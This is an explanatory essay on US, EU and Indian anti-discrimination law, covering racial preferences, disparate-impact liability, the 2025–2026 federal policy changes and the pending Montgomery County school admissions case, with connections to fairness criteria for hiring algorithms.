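American courts apply their strictest test to racial preferences by government, which must have a compelling reason and go no further than that reason requires. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a medical school had reserved 16 of its 100 places for disadvantaged minority students. Justice Powell, whose opinion decided the case, accepted that a state may remedy discrimination that a court, legislature or agency has identified. He rejected remedies for "societal discrimination", which he called "an amorphous concept of injury". But he allowed universities to consider race to achieve a diverse student body, and for the next 45 years they mostly defended their preferences as a means to diversity rather than as compensation.

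The Court applied the distinction to public contracts in *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989). Half of Richmond's residents were black, but minority firms had received less than 1 per cent of the city's main construction contracts. The city required its contractors to subcontract at least 30 per cent of each contract's value to minority firms. The Court struck this down because the city had not shown how many minority firms were qualified for the work, or who had discriminated against them. Justice O'Connor wrote that it was "sheer speculation" how many minority firms would have existed without past discrimination in society. She would have let the city act if it had helped to finance an industry that shut out qualified minority firms.

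The Court accepted a demanding remedy where the evidence of discrimination was strong. Alabama's state police had not employed a black trooper in 37 years. In *United States v. Paradise* (1987), the Court upheld an order that half of certain promotions go to black troopers, as long as qualified candidates were available. The troopers who gained did not have to prove that they had been victims. The law thus requires an identified wrongdoer but does not always require the beneficiaries to be identified victims. Philosophical critics of preference, by contrast, objected both to burdening people who had done no wrong and to benefiting people who had not been victims.

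Private employers had more freedom. Kaiser Aluminum reserved half the training places at one plant for black workers, who held under 2 per cent of the plant's skilled jobs but made up 39 per cent of the local workforce. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Court allowed this without proof that Kaiser had discriminated, because the plan was temporary and addressed an obvious racial imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs.

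In the 2023 Harvard ruling, the Court ended preferences based on diversity but kept an exception for remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute". In her dissent, Justice Jackson imagined two applicants to the University of North Carolina. John, who is white, would be the seventh generation of his family to graduate there, while James, who is black, would be the first in his, because the university had long excluded his ancestors. She argued that ignoring race would let the university consider the advantages John inherited but not the reason James lacks them.

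Her example comes close to meeting the majority's test, since James is applying to the university that excluded his family. The university would still have to show how that exclusion affects today's applicants. A selector with no such history could not use the exception, even if its applicants had lost just as much.

### Separate cut-offs

The most direct way to satisfy either statistical criterion is to set a different cut-off for each group. In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting scores on hiring tests or using different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban probably also covers scores produced by hiring software.

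Congress was reacting to a practice much like Roemer's rankings. In the 1980s, the federal employment service referred people to employers using aptitude scores converted into percentiles within three groups: black, Hispanic and other applicants. In 1989, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences defended adjusting the scores, arguing that the test predicted performance only moderately well and so wrongly screened out able minority workers more often than able white workers. Congress therefore rejected an adjustment that had been justified by error rates as well as by parity.

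In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of an exam for promotion to lieutenant after 25 of 43 white firefighters passed but only 6 of 19 black firefighters did. The black pass rate was 54 per cent of the white one, well below four-fifths, and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Court held that discarding the results was intentional discrimination against those who had done well. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a lawsuit, and unequal pass rates alone do not provide one.

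Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that the city had good reason to doubt the exam. The written part counted for 60 per cent of the score because of an old union contract, and other cities had found better ways to test whether someone can command a fire crew.

The majority did allow employers to consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. By analogy, a firm might compare several models before using any of them and choose one with a smaller gap between groups, while applying the same rule to every applicant. How much of this the law permits is now disputed, because the Trump administration regards even a neutral rule as discriminatory if its purpose is to change the racial balance.

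### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Justice Department's legal advisers followed with an opinion on 9 June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional, and that Title VII itself is constitutional only with three limits:

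- A practice counts as job-related if it is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Diplomas, aptitude tests and background checks meet this standard unless someone shows otherwise.
- The worker must prove that the particular practice caused the gap, not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The worker must also prove that an alternative would be equally effective, including in cost, and have a smaller impact.

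On this reading, disparate impact is only a way to detect hidden intent. The opinion relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act similarly.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion presumes some practices lawful, including the diploma requirement that Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. The office replies that the facts in *Griggs* suggested intent to discriminate, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But a company without that history could use the same requirement with little legal risk.

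Other agencies took similar steps. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule on 22 April 2026 stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The rule also changes the terms for special purpose credit programmes, the form of lending that So and D'Ignazio modelled as a remedy. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, issued in August, ends the agency's disparate-impact claims "in any context" and lists the four-fifths rule among suspect statistical methods. The FTC will still pursue lenders that discriminate intentionally.

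In July, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. The guidelines had invited employers to consider the effects of discrimination "by other persons or institutions", which the Office of Legal Counsel considers too broad a basis for a remedy. Representative Bobby Scott defended the guidelines as clear advice that employers had relied on for nearly 50 years (House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, *Scott Condemns Rescission of Affirmative Action Guidance*, 2026). The *Weber* decision still stands (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026).

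The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. It aimed to finish in November 2026, with the withdrawal taking effect in January 2027. The White House was reviewing the plan in October, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the plan as close to completion.

None of this repeals Title VII. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), workers and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases, and employers still have to show that their practices are job-related. Without the guidelines, employers lose the accepted method of showing this. The EEOC could not abolish the doctrine by regulation, because its power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, records and reports, as the EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* acknowledges. Some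 states, by contrast, require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

Schools and universities that receive federal money, by contrast, are covered by Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* explains that private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate-impact suits under Title VI. Only federal agencies could enforce disparate-impact rules against these institutions, and the Justice Department repealed parts of its own rules in December 2025.

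### The dispute over disparate impact

Critics mainly object that the doctrine pushes employers towards quotas. An employer can avoid lawsuits by equalizing its selection rates, which may be cheaper than running a study to show that a test predicts performance. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one such study. In its view, the government may not pressure private employers into making racial decisions that the Constitution forbids the government to make.

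Critics of disparate-impact doctrine also object to its breadth. The law professor Gail Heriot offered to give $10,000 to charity if anyone could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and affected no racial, religious, national or sex group more than another, and she has not had to pay. If nearly every requirement has a disparate impact, officials can choose whom to pursue. Justice Thomas argues that a gap at one institution often reflects differences that arose elsewhere, so it is a poor reason to presume that the institution discriminated. The FTC concludes that ordinary discrimination cases are enough, because judges have long experience recognizing false excuses.

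Defenders reply that the 1991 Act settles much of this. In 1989, the Supreme Court had made the employer's defence easier in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. Congress responded by shifting the burden of proof back to the employer and declaring that "business necessity" should mean what it had meant before that decision. A standard that any rational practice can meet is hard to reconcile with this history. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that courts must read the statute narrowly if a broader reading would make it unconstitutional.

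Removing a useless requirement also differs from preferring a group. When Duke Power dropped its diploma rule, it had to consider white workers without diplomas too, and in the 1960 census two-thirds of the state's white men had not finished high school. An employer with a sound test wins, so Heriot's challenge does not show that nearly every requirement is unlawful. Defenders also need not dispute Justice Thomas's view that unequal rates do not prove discrimination, because when rates are unequal the employer only has to explain a practice that excludes many people.

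Intent is a particularly poor test for computer programs, which can copy favouritism from past records even if nobody at the firm wants them to. The EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, raised this concern when the agency stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints, warning about "inherent biases" in AI hiring tools (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*).

The two sides also disagree about collecting data. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports on race and sex that large employers have filed since 1966. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports may encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups said the agency would lose a critical tool for finding discrimination. Without records of race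 and sex, an auditor cannot check for demographic parity or equalized odds.

In lending, the dispute is over whether the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) holds that the statute concerns a lender's state of mind, not the results of its decisions. The advocacy group Free Press maintains in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the Act does allow such claims. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

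The critics' argument that employers are pressured to equalize their selection rates is strongest for small employers, which can rarely afford a validation study. But it is a better argument for making validation cheaper than for a presumption in favour of almost every requirement. That presumption would give employers less reason to equalize their rates, but also less reason to find out whether a diploma predicts job performance.

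### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. The case concerns four selective middle schools in Maryland that admit students without considering their race. A parents' group says the district designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The lower courts ruled for the district because Asian Americans' share of places was larger than their share of applicants.

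The Court will decide whether people who challenge a neutral policy as racially discriminatory must show that their group as a whole received a smaller share of the places than its share of the applicants. The question concerns how to prove intentional discrimination under the Constitution, not whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is valid, although Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the case could affect employment law.

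The lower courts' test uses demographic parity as a defence, because a group's share of places is at least as large as its share of applicants exactly when its selection rate is at least average. In an earlier case about a Virginia high school, Asian Americans' share of offers fell from 73 to 54 per cent after a change in policy. Their claim failed because they made up only 49 per cent of applicants.

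Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, objects that this lets officials deliberately reduce a group's numbers as long as they do not go below parity. The appeals court in the Virginia case had rejected comparing results before and after a change because doing so would turn the old results into a permanent quota. But an applicant who would have won a place under a policy adopted for nondiscriminatory reasons has lost it because of her race, however well her group does overall. The Court accepted the same individual complaint in *Teal*.

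PRRAC (2026), a civil rights group that supports the district, says the schools could still win in the lower courts if they lose on this question. It worries more that the justices will go further and cast doubt on neutral policies meant to increase diversity. Such a ruling could also affect plans that admit the top share of students from each high school.

### Europe and India

European Union law has a counterpart to disparate impact called indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law also allows preferences as a remedy more readily than United States law does. The EU's treaties and directives allow member states to "prevent or compensate for disadvantages" linked to sex or ethnic origin without having to identify who caused them.

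The EU's Court of Justice has nevertheless kept hiring preferences narrow. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions based on a man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified woman. Like Thomson's main argument, these rulings support preferences only between equally qualified candidates, and such preferences may not be enough to reach parity.

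India goes much further, with a constitution that permits reserved places for groups that have suffered from caste and social exclusion. In central government jobs and universities, 15 per cent of places are for Scheduled Castes (groups once treated as untouchable), 7.5 per cent for Scheduled Tribes and 27 per cent for Other Backward Classes. Entrance exams openly use lower cut-offs for these groups. The quotas for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes roughly match their shares of the population rather than of applicants, so they need not equalize selection rates. If a group gets 15 per cent of the places but makes up only 10 per cent of applicants, its selection rate is about 1.6 times everyone else's.

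In 1992 the Indian Supreme Court excluded the better-off members of the Other Backward Classes, known as the "creamy layer", from reservations, in response to the concern that preferences help those who need them least. It also generally limited reservations to half of all places. In 2019 Parliament added another 10 per cent for poor people outside the existing categories, and the Court upheld this in 2022. These newer places depend on present poverty, so an applicant can qualify without belonging to a group with a history of exclusion.
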